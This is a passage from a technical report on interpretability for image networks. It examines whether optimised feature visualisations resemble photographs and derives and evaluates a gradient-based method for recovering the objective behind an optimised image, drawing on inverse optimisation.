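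The score is very sensitive to small changes in s_vis when s_same and s_diff are close. If s_same is 0.32 and s_diff is 0.30 in some layer, a change of 0.02 in s_vis moves the score from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues excluded only layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so a picture with cat faces scattered across it loses similarity just because of its layout. It also doesn't identify which earlier activations caused the final one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that, in the later layers, a high correlation does not prove that the activations arose in the same way.

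A deeper problem with the test is that optimised images are partly meant to leave out whatever merely accompanies the feature. Photographs of aeroplanes share a blue sky, which makes them similar in many layers. An image showing only what activates the unit would lack the sky and score lower. A realistic image can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass because every cow in the training data stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test, but a viewer could mistake the unit for a cow detector.

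They also tested a prediction suggested by the theory, that people should find units closer to linear easier to interpret. A search that follows the gradient moves in a straight line for a linear unit but keeps turning for a strongly curved one. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started searches from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most and measured the angles between successive gradients. They then compared these angles with scores from an earlier experiment on how well people could interpret the same units.

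The rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.001), so units whose gradients turned less tended to be easier to interpret. This accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranks. The correlation appeared only for the first few of the 512 steps and faded when the researchers included the rest. A second measure, the distance between the search's path and a straight line from start to finish, had a correlation of 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which is reasonable because the result depends on how many steps are included.

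### Making optimised images behave more like photographs

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) responded to an early version of these results with a modified search that adjusts pixels directly instead of Fourier coefficients. They first look for an image that the network is about equally likely to assign to any class, then raise the logit of the chosen class while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. They tuned the random transformations so that the results, which they call prototypes, would activate the network in much the same way as photographs.

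To test the method, they generated prototypes for 11 random classes on ResNet-18 and InceptionV1, and averaged the activations of 100 photographs per class. They then compared both the prototypes and the individual photographs with this average:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Layers of ResNet-18 where the prototype was closer to the average than single photographs were, by total absolute difference | 55 of 67 |
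| The same for InceptionV1 | 150 of 223 |
| Average Spearman correlation of prototypes with the class average | 0.54 ± 0.06 |
| Average Spearman correlation of single photographs with the class average | 0.50 ± 0.05 |

For three example classes on ResNet-18, the prototypes scored between 0.53 and 0.61, while images from a standard implementation of the 2017 Fourier method scored between 0.22 and 0.33. Much of the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on how the search is run.

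The comparison with photographs is less convincing, because being close to an average does not make an image typical. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for half the photographs of a class and 2 for the other half. The average is 1, so every photograph is at distance 1 from it, while an image that makes the unit output 1 matches it exactly. A prototype that blends features from many photographs could likewise be closer to the average than any of them. The difference between 0.54 and 0.50 is also small compared with the reported spread, and this same measure was used for tuning.

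Tagade and Rumbelow answer the impossibility theorems by pointing out that test sets have the same limitation, since two models can agree on every test image and still differ on a future one. They therefore present visualisation as a complement to testing rather than a replacement. The comparison holds for absolute guarantees, but a random test set also supports a statistical guarantee. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, its error rate on photographs of that kind is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. An optimised image supports no such estimate because it is a deliberately extreme case.

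A class can also depend on more features than a few prototypes show. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes an entry that used the method to look for trojans, hidden triggers that make a network predict a particular class. If the network has also learned many natural features for that class, finding the trigger reliably would probably require optimising more images at once, with a carefully tuned reward for diversity. According to the report, this may make the method hard to use at scale.

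The search in *Feature Accentuation*, which starts from a photograph I₀, maximises

x·y(τ(I)) − λ‖a(τ(I)) − a(τ(I₀))‖,

where a(I) is the list of activations in a chosen layer, τ is a random transformation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a similar test of internal activations, ordinary visualisations again scored poorly. The accentuated images were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. The penalty ties the image's activations to those of a photograph, so some of this similarity is built in. With λ = 0, the result drifted towards the internal activations of an ordinary visualisation.

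An accentuated image can still be misleading. Maximising the "school bus" logit from a photograph of an iguana added bus-like features to the picture, although the iguana strongly inhibited that logit. Someone who saw only the result might think the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The paper therefore adds a mask that shows only the regions that mattered to the unit in the original photograph. It also warns that exposing a misleading cue may require an unnatural image, which the penalty discourages.

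The 2025 method of Görgün and colleagues goes further in one of the directions the critics suggested, by no longer maximising a unit. It optimises instead for similarity to the activations of real images, so a high similarity score would be weak evidence for the method.

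## Recovering the objective from the gradient at the optimised image

As mentioned at the start, Reinbold and Westermann define the inverse as the objective under which the observed image is most likely. If h(I; x) is the probability density with which a search for the objective x returns the image I, the inverse is

x̂ = arg max h(I*; x),

where x ranges over all objectives of length one. In statistics, this is the maximum-likelihood estimate of x. If several objectives give I* the same density, each of them is an equally good answer.

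Estimating h directly is hopeless for a real network. It would take many runs for every candidate objective, and those runs would almost never return exactly I*. Reinbold and Westermann rely instead on the fact that a search stops at or near a local maximum, where the gradient of the score is zero. If f_x is the score under the objective x, they look for the objective whose gradient at the observed image is smallest:

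min ‖∇f_x(I*)‖² over all x of length one.

The gradient vanishes only if the image is free to change in every direction. When a pixel has reached its upper limit, for example, increasing it further may still raise the score. The search therefore adjusts an unbounded number z for each colour value and sets that value to 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The gradients below are taken with respect to z.

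### The gradient of the cosine-weighted score

The method covers scores of the form

S = (x·y)(x·ȳ)^k,

where y is the feature response and ȳ = y/‖y‖ is the same vector scaled to length one. Since x also has length one, x·ȳ is the cosine of the angle between x and y. Setting k = 0 gives the plain score x·y. Most of the experiments used k = 2.

Let q = x·ȳ. When y changes, q changes at the rate (x − qȳ)/‖y‖, so the product rule gives

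∂S/∂y = q^k x + (x·y) k q^(k−1) (x − qȳ)/‖y‖.

Replacing (x·y)/‖y‖ by q simplifies this to

∂S/∂y = q^k x + k q^k (x − qȳ) = (k + 1) q^k [x − k/(k+1) (ȳ·x) ȳ].

The expression in square brackets equals Z_k x, where

Z_k = Id − k/(k+1) ȳȳᵀ.

Here Id is the identity matrix, and ȳȳᵀ projects a vector onto the direction of y. Multiplying by Z_k therefore divides the part of x along y by k + 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image's adjustable numbers is

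∇f_x = (k + 1) q^k xᵀ Z_k Dy.

Reinbold and Westermann drop the factor (k + 1)q^k. For k ≥ 1, this factor is zero whenever x is perpendicular to y, so with 512 units, keeping it would add a 511-dimensional space of false solutions at every image. Dropping it loses no maximum with a positive score. The score equals (x·y)^(k+1)/‖y‖^k, so where x·y = 0 it has a minimum if k is odd, and normally changes from negative to positive if k is even. The remaining expression, xᵀZ_k Dy, is linear in x, so the problem can be solved without another search.

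### The smallest singular value

Let M = Z_k Dy. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

M = Σ σⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ.

The left-singular vectors uⱼ are perpendicular directions of length one in the space of objectives, and the vⱼ are perpendicular directions of change in the image. The singular values σⱼ are zero or positive, numbered here from the smallest up. For any objective x,

‖xᵀM‖² = Σ σⱼ² (x·uⱼ)².

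The squares (x·uⱼ)² add up to one, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the σⱼ². It is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest σⱼ², so the minimum is at x = u₁.

Computing M takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass per unit. For the GoogLeNet layer with 512 channels, M has 150,528 columns, so Reinbold and Westermann work with the 512 × 512 matrix MMᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the uⱼ. The backward passes took 0.7 seconds per image and the solution another 0.2 seconds, while producing the image took 17.3 seconds. Using MMᵀ loses some precision because its eigenvalues are the squares σⱼ². In single-precision arithmetic, singular values below a few ten-thousandths of the largest are lost to rounding errors.

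The leftover gradient limits the error. Suppose the true objective x leaves a gradient of size r = ‖xᵀM‖ because the search stopped early. The part of x perpendicular to u₁ contributes at least σ₂² times its squared length to r², so the angle α between x and the answer, ignoring the sign, satisfies

sin α ≤ r/σ₂.

With r = 0.01 and σ₂ = 0.05, the recovered direction is at most 11.5° off. If σ₂ is also 0.01, the bound is uninformative because two different directions fit the image about equally well.

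The decomposition does not determine the sign of u₁, because −u₁ gives the same gradient size. For odd k the sign does not matter, since x and −x give every image the same score. For even k, reversing x turns each maximum into a minimum. Someone with the network can then find the sign by making several small random changes to the image, since the score should fall under the correct sign and rise under the other. Reinbold and Westermann did not determine the sign and measured the smaller of the two possible angles to the true objective.

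### An image with one angle

Suppose a single angle θ determines the image, and two units respond with

y = (1 + cos θ, 1 + sin θ).

With k = 0 and x = (1, 0), the score is 1 + cos θ, so the search ends at θ = 0. The feature response there is (2, 1), which points 26.6° away from x, so using the response as a guess for the objective would be wrong by that angle.

The Jacobian, written as a row, is Dy = (−sin θ, cos θ), which equals (0, 1) at θ = 0. The gradient under a candidate objective (x₁, x₂) is therefore x₂, which is zero only for (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The method recovers the objective exactly, apart from its sign. The constant 1 added to each unit moved the response away from the objective, but it does not change the Jacobian.

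If the search stops at θ = 0.1 radians instead, the condition −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ = 0 gives the objective (cos 0.1, sin 0.1), which is off by 5.7°. The gradient under this wrong objective is exactly zero, so its size doesn't reveal the error. With one adjustable number and two units, some objective always fits perfectly. Ordinary images have many more adjustable numbers than units, so a large leftover gradient can show that no objective fits.

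Inverting the image also requires knowing k. With k = 2, the search for (1, 0) ends at about θ = −25.3°, where the response is (1.90, 0.57), only 16.7° from x. The formula for k = 2 recovers (1, 0) from this image, but the formula for k = 0 returns a direction 25.3° away from (1, 0).

For very large k, Z_k approaches Id − ȳȳᵀ, which removes the direction of y. The vector ȳ then gives a gradient close to zero at every image, and the formula's answer approaches the feature response. At θ = 0, for instance, the formula with k = 100 returns a direction 26.3° from (1, 0), almost the same as the response. Reinbold and Westermann note that this limit makes sense, because a large k also makes the search push the response towards the direction of the objective. But the formula returns roughly ȳ for any image, even one that no search produced, so a small leftover gradient at large k is not evidence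 that the image is an optimum.

### Removing null directions

Adding a third unit that always outputs 1 to the example makes the Jacobian at θ = 0 equal to (0, 1, 0). The gradient then vanishes for every objective of the form (cos a, 0, sin a). These include the true objective (1, 0, 0), but also (0, 0, 1), which gives every image the same score. Excluding the constant unit forces the third weight to zero and leaves ±(1, 0, 0).

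In a real network, a null direction gives a singular value of zero at every image, so the method may return it regardless of the objective. Reinbold and Westermann restrict the answer to a *critical space* C, which consists of the directions perpendicular to all null directions. They don't derive C from the network's weights but estimate it from sample runs:

1. Draw random objectives and run a search for each.
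2. At each optimised image, compute Dy and keep the left-singular vectors whose singular values are below a fraction ρ of the largest one.
3. Take the spaces spanned by the vectors from two runs, and pair up the directions in them that lie closest together.
4. Drop pairs more than 45° apart, and replace each remaining pair by a direction between the two, weighted by the number of runs already merged into each space.
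5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only one space is left. C is everything perpendicular to it.

The three-unit example shows why this takes several runs. The run for (1, 0, 0) gives two candidate null directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), since an objective always has zero gradient at its own peak. The run for (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Only (0, 0, 1) appears in both, so the merging step keeps it and drops (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are 90° apart. If the second objective had been only 30° from the first, the procedure would have kept that pair too and wrongly treated a useful direction as null. Correcting this would take another run with a more distant objective.

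The result depends on ρ and on the order of merging. Reinbold and Westermann suggest trying several critical spaces on the sampled objectives, which are known, and keeping the one that recovers them best. They also control how sparse the sampled objectives are, because people usually visualise single units, and a uniformly random direction in a space with many units almost never concentrates on a few of them.

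For k > 0 the constraint is Z_k x ∈ C, because the gradient contains Z_k x rather than x. This works for a dead unit or a pair of duplicate units, where the null combination n·y is always zero. It can fail when n·y has a constant nonzero value κ, because the cosine factor then makes the null direction affect the search. In the earlier example with outputs b and 1, the search for (1, 3) with k = 2 ended at about b = 0.55. At that image Z₂x points exactly along the null direction (0, 1), so the constraint rules out the correct objective and the method returns one about 42° away. Without the constraint, the method would have recovered (1, 3), rescaled to length one.

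### Penalties, limits and random transformations

The condition has to match the search that produced the image. If the search maximised x·y − R(I) with a known penalty R, the gradient of x·y at the optimum equals the gradient of the penalty instead of zero:

xᵀDy = ∇R.

Ordinary least squares can then find x. If the network copies its image, so that y(I) = I, and the penalty is ½‖I‖², the best image is I = x, and the equation returns x with the correct sign. If the calculation ignored the penalty, it could not identify x here, because Dy is the identity matrix and every objective of length one leaves a gradient of size 1. Null directions remain ambiguous with or without a penalty.

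A search that fixes the length of the image vector needs a similar adjustment. At its best image, the gradient with respect to the pixels points along the image itself, since only a longer image could raise the score, so one would minimise only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the image. If the search randomly shifts and rotates the image, the gradient is zero only on average over those transformations, and for k = 0 one would have to replace Dy with the average of many Jacobians. Reinbold and Westermann's method includes neither penalties nor transformations, and they name both as future work.

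The sigmoid also causes a problem for very bright and very dark pixels. Its slope approaches zero there, so the corresponding entries of Dy shrink whatever the objective is. Suppose a network copies two pixels, the objective is (0.6, 0.8), and a plain gradient search starts with the same z for both. After a long time t, the slopes are about 1/(0.6t) and 1/(0.8t). The second slope is smaller, so the method returns (0, 1), 36.9° from the true objective. Both pixels are nearly white by then, as they would be for any objective with two positive weights.

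### What the vanishing gradient leaves out

The objective with the smallest gradient is not always the most likely one, even when the search stops close to a peak. The following derivation of the difference is new to this report, not taken from Reinbold and Westermann.

Suppose a run stops at adjustable numbers z where the gradient ∇f_x(z) is a random vector ε instead of zero. Let ε be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s in every direction. Close to a peak with no flat directions, each value of ε corresponds to one z. Let H_x be the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A small region around z with volume V then corresponds to a region of gradients with volume |det H_x| V. The change-of-variables rule multiplies the Gaussian density by this factor, which gives

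log h(z; x) = −‖∇f_x(z)‖²/(2s²) + log |det H_x(z)| + constant.

The gradient method uses only the first term, and for k > 0 it also leaves out the factor (k + 1)q^k. The second term favours objectives with a sharply curved peak at the image.

To see why, suppose an image has one adjustable number, z, and there are two candidate objectives, A and B. The score has curvature 1 and peaks at z = 0.1 under A, and has curvature 10 and peaks at z = 0.01 under B. At z = 0, both gradients are 0.1, so the gradient condition cannot distinguish the two objectives. But the same distribution of leftover gradients spreads A's images over a range of z ten times as wide as B's, so an image at z = 0 is ten times as likely under B.

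This calculation assumes that the noise does not depend on the objective, which is roughly true if every run stops at the same gradient size. If every run instead takes a fixed number of steps, the remaining gradient depends on the objective's curvature, because plain gradient ascent with a small step size approaches a sharp peak faster than a gentle one.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, derived a similar formula under a different assumption. They wanted to use recordings of an expert, such as a skilled driver, to infer what the expert is trying to achieve. In their model, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They approximated the reward near the recorded actions by a quadratic function, so the actions need only be locally optimal. For example, recordings of a driver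 who took an indirect route would still be informative if the driver took every turn perfectly.

With g for the gradient and H for the second-derivative matrix, the assumptions compare as follows:

| Assumption | Log-likelihood, apart from constants | Likelihood of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover gradient has the same spread s for every objective | −‖g‖²/(2s²) + log \|det H\| | 10 |
| Probability is proportional to the exponential of the score | ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) | 3.2 |
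| Distance from the peak has the same spread d for every objective | −‖H⁻¹g‖²/(2d²) | 1.6 for d = 0.1 |

If the distance from the peak stays the same, the determinant cancels. The weight given to curvature should therefore depend on how the runs were stopped, and a single image is not enough to determine this.

Levine and Koltun's formula also helps with the sign. Its logarithm is undefined when det(−H) is not positive. They describe such an example as lying in a valley instead of on a peak. Since their optimiser needs a valid starting point, they add an artificial reward term with zero gradient and negative curvature, double its weight until every example lies on a peak, and then gradually remove it.

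The determinant would be difficult to compute for an image, because H has about 23 billion entries for a 224 × 224 colour image. If many slightly different images tie for the highest score, as they do along a flat ridge, the determinant is zero. A network built only from weighted sums and rectifiers has no curvature almost everywhere, so any curvature has to come from the parameterisation, the cosine factor or a penalty.

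The gradient also contains no information about how often a search reaches a given peak. Suppose two objectives have identically shaped peaks at the observed image, but 90% of random starts lead there under one and 10% under the other. The gradient is zero in both cases, although the image is nine times as likely under the first objective. Explicit likelihood models have to account for the probability of reaching the peak.

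### Inverse optimisation

The same problem occurs outside neural networks. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes a field in which researchers start with decisions and look for an objective or constraints that make those decisions exactly or approximately optimal. Economists, for example, infer what consumers value from what they buy at different prices.

*Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) proposed the method most similar to the gradient method, nine years earlier. The method writes the unknown objective as a weighted sum of known functions, much as x·y is a weighted sum of activations. It then measures how far each observed decision is from satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero-gradient condition to problems with constraints. These violations, called residuals, are linear in the weights and in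 the auxiliary numbers that represent the constraints, so ordinary convex optimisation can find the weights that give the smallest residuals.

They also found false answers of the same kind. A constant objective makes every permitted decision optimal, so any weights that make the weighted sum constant, including all zeros, fit any data, just as a null direction does. They generally prevent this by fixing the weight of a part of the objective that they already know, such as the price paid in their consumer example. In activation maximisation, a known penalty R plays that role, which is why it also fixes the scale and the sign.

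*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) notes that methods based on the optimality conditions assume a convex problem. In such a problem, any decision that satisfies the conditions is a global optimum. A deep network's score lacks this property, so its gradient may be zero at a local maximum, a minimum or a saddle point. The calculation is still easy because the gradient is linear in x, but it no longer guarantees that the image maximises the recovered objective.

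Noise is a separate difficulty. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that the residual method can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data. In their counterexample, someone picks a number d between 0 and 10 to minimise d² − (θ + u)d, where u is known and θ is not. The true θ is 10, so the best decision is 5 when u = 0, and 10, the upper limit, when u = 20. Each observation is either 1 too high or 1 too low, so the recorded decisions are 4, 6, 9 and 11, all equally common.

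At u = 0, the gradient would be zero at 4 if θ were 8 and at 6 if θ were 12, and these errors roughly balance. At u = 20, the observed decision of 9 lies inside the limit and would have zero gradient only if θ were −2. The decision of 11 would require θ = 2. These two observations lower the estimate to about 6.59. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) describes a related failure in a stricter version of the method. A noisy observation almost never lies exactly on a constraint, so the calculation proceeds as if the problem had no constraints.

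Aswani and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to how the method measures error. It measures how suboptimal a decision is, whereas the noise changes the decision itself. The error was much larger when optimal decisions lay on the boundary of the permitted range. In a simulated linear problem, where almost all optimal decisions lie on the boundary, the average error of the residual method was 0.87 with 10 observations and 0.82 with 1,000. In a quadratic problem with more optima inside the permitted range, it fell from 0.51 to 0.02.

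A similar bias can affect activation maximisation even without a boundary. Suppose the image has one adjustable number z, the units are y₁ = −5z² and y₂ = −½(z − 0.05)², and the true objective is (1, 0). Runs stop at z = 0.1 or z = −0.1 equally often. Minimising the average squared gradient over many such images returns a direction 84° from the true objective. This direction combines the units so that their curvatures almost cancel, leaving a slope of about 0.05 everywhere, whereas the true objective has a slope of 1 or −1 where the runs stopped. Minimising the gradient therefore favours scores that hardly change with the image, and the log-determinant term counteracts this bias.

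Aswani and colleagues instead propose choosing the objective whose optimum lies closest to the observations. In the example with two units, the images average z = 0, and only the objective y₁ alone peaks there, so this rule recovers (1, 0). However, the rule requires knowing the optimum for every candidate objective. They prove that the general problem is NP-hard even when each optimum is easy to find, which means that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Their simplest algorithm tries a grid of candidates and is practical for at most four or five unknown parameters, whereas an objective for the GoogLeNet layer has 511.

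*A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) notes that Keshavarz and colleagues designed their measure for decisions without noise. An optimised image comes close to that setting if the run was long and converged well, but not if it was short or used random transformations.

More images of the same objective would not remove every ambiguity. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) notes that repeated observations of one fixed problem typically do not determine its parameters. In a linear problem with a unique best decision, that decision is a corner of the permitted region, and many objectives share it. Consumer data avoid some of this ambiguity because prices change between purchases. In activation maximisation, the network and the permitted images stay the same, so further runs can average out noise but cannot distinguish objectives that share a corner. Changing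 the permitted images can distinguish them. In the network that copies two pixels, for example, if the image has a fixed length instead of limited pixel values, the best image is the objective itself, so different objectives give different images. This method requires being able to request a new search for the unknown objective.

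## How well the recovery worked in experiments

In 2020, Reinbold and Westermann tested the gradient method on images they had generated by running the search on objectives they chose. They measured the error as the angle between the recovered objective and the true one. This angle is at most 90° because the method does not determine the objective's sign.

### Networks, objectives and searches

The tests used a middle layer of GoogLeNet, two layers of a DenseNet that sorts 32 × 32 pixel images into ten classes, and one layer of SRNet, a super-resolution network that upscales images of a surface's geometry. The table gives the time per image, in seconds, on a server with a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

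| Network and layer | Units | Search | Jacobian | Recovery | Second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, inception 4c | 512 | 17.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| DenseNet, last layer | 10 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| DenseNet, dense3 block | 342 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| SRNet, eighth residual block | 64 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

The second search, explained below, checks the answer. In every case the recovery took far less time than producing the image. The computation it requires grows with the number of adjustable image values times the square of the number of units, as long as there are more image values than units.

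To cover both single units and broad mixtures, the researchers controlled how sparse their objectives were. They used Hoyer's measure, which for n units is

sparseness(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖x‖₂ is the length of x. The measure is 1 for a single unit and 0 when all the weights are equal. With 512 units, an equal mixture of 140 of them has a sparseness of about 0.5. Uniformly random directions would nearly all have a sparseness of about 0.2, so the researchers first drew a sparseness between 0 and 1 and then adjusted a random direction until it matched. They had a practical reason for this. An earlier procedure for finding null directions, which they abandoned, often settled on an answer that worked badly for single units when they gave it uniformly random objectives. All the weights were non-negative, and they added some pure single-unit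 objectives to the sample.

Each search began with Adam and finished with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the score from recent gradients and so can find a nearby maximum more precisely. GoogLeNet took 3,000 steps of Adam and 500 of L-BFGS, and the other networks took 800 and 300. This is much more thorough than a typical visualisation run, because the method relies on the gradient being close to zero. Unless stated otherwise, the score included the squared cosine factor (k = 2), and the program reduced each channel to one number by averaging its local maxima.

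### The main result

Reinbold and Westermann tested the recovery on GoogLeNet with 150 objectives of varying sparseness and 150 single units. The recovered objectives were about 10° from the true ones, with very few outliers. The feature response, which could serve as a simple guess for the objective, was about 45° away, with a wide spread.

For a single unit, an error of 10° still leaves a weight of 0.98 on the right unit and at most 0.17 on any other. The right unit keeps the largest weight whenever the error is below 45°, so the feature response may often be good enough to identify a single unit. Reducing the error from 45° to 10° matters more for mixtures, where the individual weights have to be right.

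For broad mixtures, the 45° figure probably overstates how well the feature response recovers the objective. The objectives and the responses of rectified units are all non-negative, and even two unrelated random directions with many non-negative weights are only about 50° apart, because their weights cannot cancel. This does not improve the gradient method's results in the same way, since nothing in its calculation forces the answer to be non-negative.

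For large k, the cosine factor makes the method's answer approach the feature response for any image, but the result shows that this did not happen at k = 2. If the response is 45° from the true objective and the recovered objective is 10° from the true objective, the recovered objective must be at least 35° from the response. The method was evidently getting information from the Jacobian that the response alone does not contain.

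### Optimising the image again

A small angle shows that the method found the right objective, but measuring the angle requires knowing that objective. Reinbold and Westermann therefore added a check that doesn't require this knowledge. They ran Adam for 500 more steps from the optimised image under the recovered objective. If the image is a maximum for that objective, it should hardly change.

They measured the change by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. For patches a and b with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_ab, the usual formula is

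SSIM = [(2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂)] / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)],

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. If someone adds independent noise as strong as the pattern already in the patch, the variance doubles while the covariance stays the same, and the score falls to about 0.67.

In GoogLeNet, almost all the images stayed much the same under their recovered objectives. They changed clearly more under the feature response, in many cases as much as under a random objective. The difference maps show that these changes were mostly at high frequencies. This fits DeepDream, where strengthening whatever an image already excites alters it considerably.

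Even under the true objective, the SSIM stayed below 1 because Adam takes large first steps after a restart. An image on a broad, stable peak drifts a little and comes back, but one on a narrow or unstable peak can end up at a different maximum. Reinbold and Westermann called an image unstable if its SSIM fell below 0.7 under its true objective. Some of that instability comes from Adam rather than the image, and continuing with L-BFGS might have moved the image less.

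The check can also pass a wrong answer. An exact null direction with no constant part has zero gradient at every image, so the search would leave the image unchanged and the SSIM would be 1. Approximate null directions are easier to catch because Adam rescales small gradients, so the search still changes the image. This may be why the check worked as well as it did on the DenseNet classifier, where null directions caused most of the problems.

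### A classifier with null directions

For the ten outputs of DenseNet's last layer, the researchers used 290 sampled objectives and the ten single classes. They repeated the test on a second DenseNet, trained similarly but without images of class 4. On both networks, the method at first returned objectives that did not resemble the true ones.

To find out why, they wrote each true objective xᵢ as a combination of the left-singular vectors uᵢⱼ at its image, ordered from the smallest singular value up, and averaged the squared coefficients over all N images:

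αⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ·uᵢⱼ)².

The method always returns the first singular vector, so α₁ is the average squared cosine of the angle between that vector and the true objective. A value near 1 means that recovery works. In GoogLeNet, α₁ was close to 1. In the first DenseNet, a substantial part of the true objectives lay along the second singular vector, and in the other DenseNet, along the third. The singular vectors before these spanned the same directions at every image, so they could not be what distinguished one image's objective from another's.

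The procedure for finding null directions identified them from 32 of the 300 images. In the first network it removed one direction, approximately (1, …, 1), which the softmax and weight decay can explain. In the second network it gave two candidate answers, depending on the threshold ρ. One removed only the all-ones direction, and the other also removed the output for class 4, a dead unit. Recovery worked well once the method excluded one direction in the first network and two in the second. With so few candidates, there was little risk of picking one that fitted the sample by chance.

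These errors cover only part of each objective, because the researchers removed the null directions from both the true and the recovered objective before comparing them. If the logits always sum to zero, the all-ones direction is null, and it accounts for 10% of the squared length of a single-class objective and 43% for a non-negative objective with a sparseness of 0.5. Removing null directions is fair because they have no effect on the image, but it means that a small error does not show that the method recovered the weights someone entered.

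Two groups of images did badly in the check. One group, the unstable images, could not be inverted accurately because, when the search has not settled, another objective may have a smaller gradient at the image than the true objective does. No choice of null directions can fix this, so a better image is needed.

Other images changed a lot under the recovered objective, even though they were stable and the method had recovered their objectives accurately. All of their objectives had a notable component along the removed directions. Reinbold and Westermann conclude that the score was not quite constant along those directions in practice. With the cosine factor, a sum of logits that is constant but not zero could also contribute.

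Every image with a large error had a low SSIM, so discarding images with a low SSIM removes the bad answers, along with some good ones.

### What happened without the cosine factor

With k = 2, the method tolerated larger numbers of units and other ways of reducing a channel to one number, with only slightly larger errors. With the plain score x·y (k = 0), its success depended strongly on how many units the objective could include:

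| Network | Number of units | Result with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| SRNet | 64 | Errors below 20° |
| DenseNet, dense3 block | 80 | Close to perfect |
| DenseNet, dense3 block | 160 | Clearly better than the feature response |
| DenseNet, dense3 block | More than 288 of 342 | Almost all errors between 70° and 90° |
| GoogLeNet | 96 | Accuracy begins to fall |
| GoogLeNet | More than 256 of 512 | Most answers perpendicular to the true objective |

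If sign is ignored, a random direction in the space of 342 units is about 87° from any given objective, so errors of 70° to 90° are not much better than guessing.

The null-direction procedure would not have helped in these cases, because the true objectives were spread over many singular vectors and there was no small set of directions to remove. In the DenseNet classifier, by contrast, one or two fixed directions pushed the true objective into second or third place.

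The cosine factor brings the response closer to the objective during the search. It also helps during recovery, because the matrix Z_k gives candidates near the response a smaller gradient, and the true objective is more likely to be near the response than an unrelated combination of units is. Reinbold and Westermann give much the same explanation. I would not read the 10° result as evidence about the Jacobian alone, since part of it comes from the score itself.

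 This limits how far the main result carries over, because the 2017 configuration that many later papers adopted normally maximises a plain channel score.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared three rules for reducing a channel to one number, using 80 filters of DenseNet's dense3 block. Without the cosine factor, taking local maxima and then averaging gave the near-perfect result in the table, but plain averaging and picking the centre position gave meaningless answers. With the factor, all three rules worked. The cancellation described earlier is a likely cause of plain averaging's failure. *Efficient Measures for Processing and Exploring Large-Scale Data Domains*, Reinbold's doctoral dissertation (2022), shows this cancellation in the first layer of a convolutional network. Summing each channel produced images of uniform colour except at the border, while taking the maximum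 over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods before summing brought out edges and stripes.

The method's two corrections are dropping the factor that vanishes when x is perpendicular to y and excluding null directions. The failures at k = 0 show that these corrections are not always sufficient for inverting feature visualisations, although the dissertation describes them as necessary and sufficient.

### Fourier images and a super-resolution network

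The choice of image parameterisation made no difference to how accurately the objectives were recovered, although the pictures looked notably different. Reinbold and Westermann compared pixels, Fourier coefficients, and Fourier coefficients scaled to favour low frequencies, on the middle layers of GoogLeNet and DenseNet with k = 2.

This is expected if the searches converged, because changing coordinates does not move the maxima. If a substantial gradient remained, changing coordinates could alter which objective has the smallest gradient. The result also means that an image does not have to look good to be invertible. A noisy image at a precise maximum is better for inversion than an attractive one from a search that stopped early.

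The researchers also tested recovery on SRNet, which takes a description of a surface instead of a photograph. The description gives the direction the surface faces at each pixel, its depth, and a mask. They wrote the direction as two angles and left one unbounded so that the search could pass through a full turn without hitting a limit. They either fixed the mask at 1 or let it vary continuously between −1 and 1, because a mask limited to discrete values has no gradient to follow. With the cosine factor, the error was at most about 5° for all 64 sampled objectives.

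SRNet gave the best results of the three networks, but it also had far fewer units than the middle layers of the other two, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the layer's size.

### Images from other sources

In all of these tests, the researchers had optimised the images themselves, for the same network and with a score whose form they knew. The 2020 experiments did not include random transformations, penalties or learned image priors, although most published visualisations use at least one of them. They also did not include ordinary photographs. The method returns an objective for any image, including a photograph, but there is no reason to expect a photograph to be near a maximum of any objective.

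The project's longer-term aim was to match units in different networks. Reinbold reports that the results were unsatisfactory, even for class outputs in networks that had learned the same task. He had expected at least the class outputs to match. He attributes the failure to the score's sensitivity to noise and high frequencies, which can leave an image far from any maximum in the second network.

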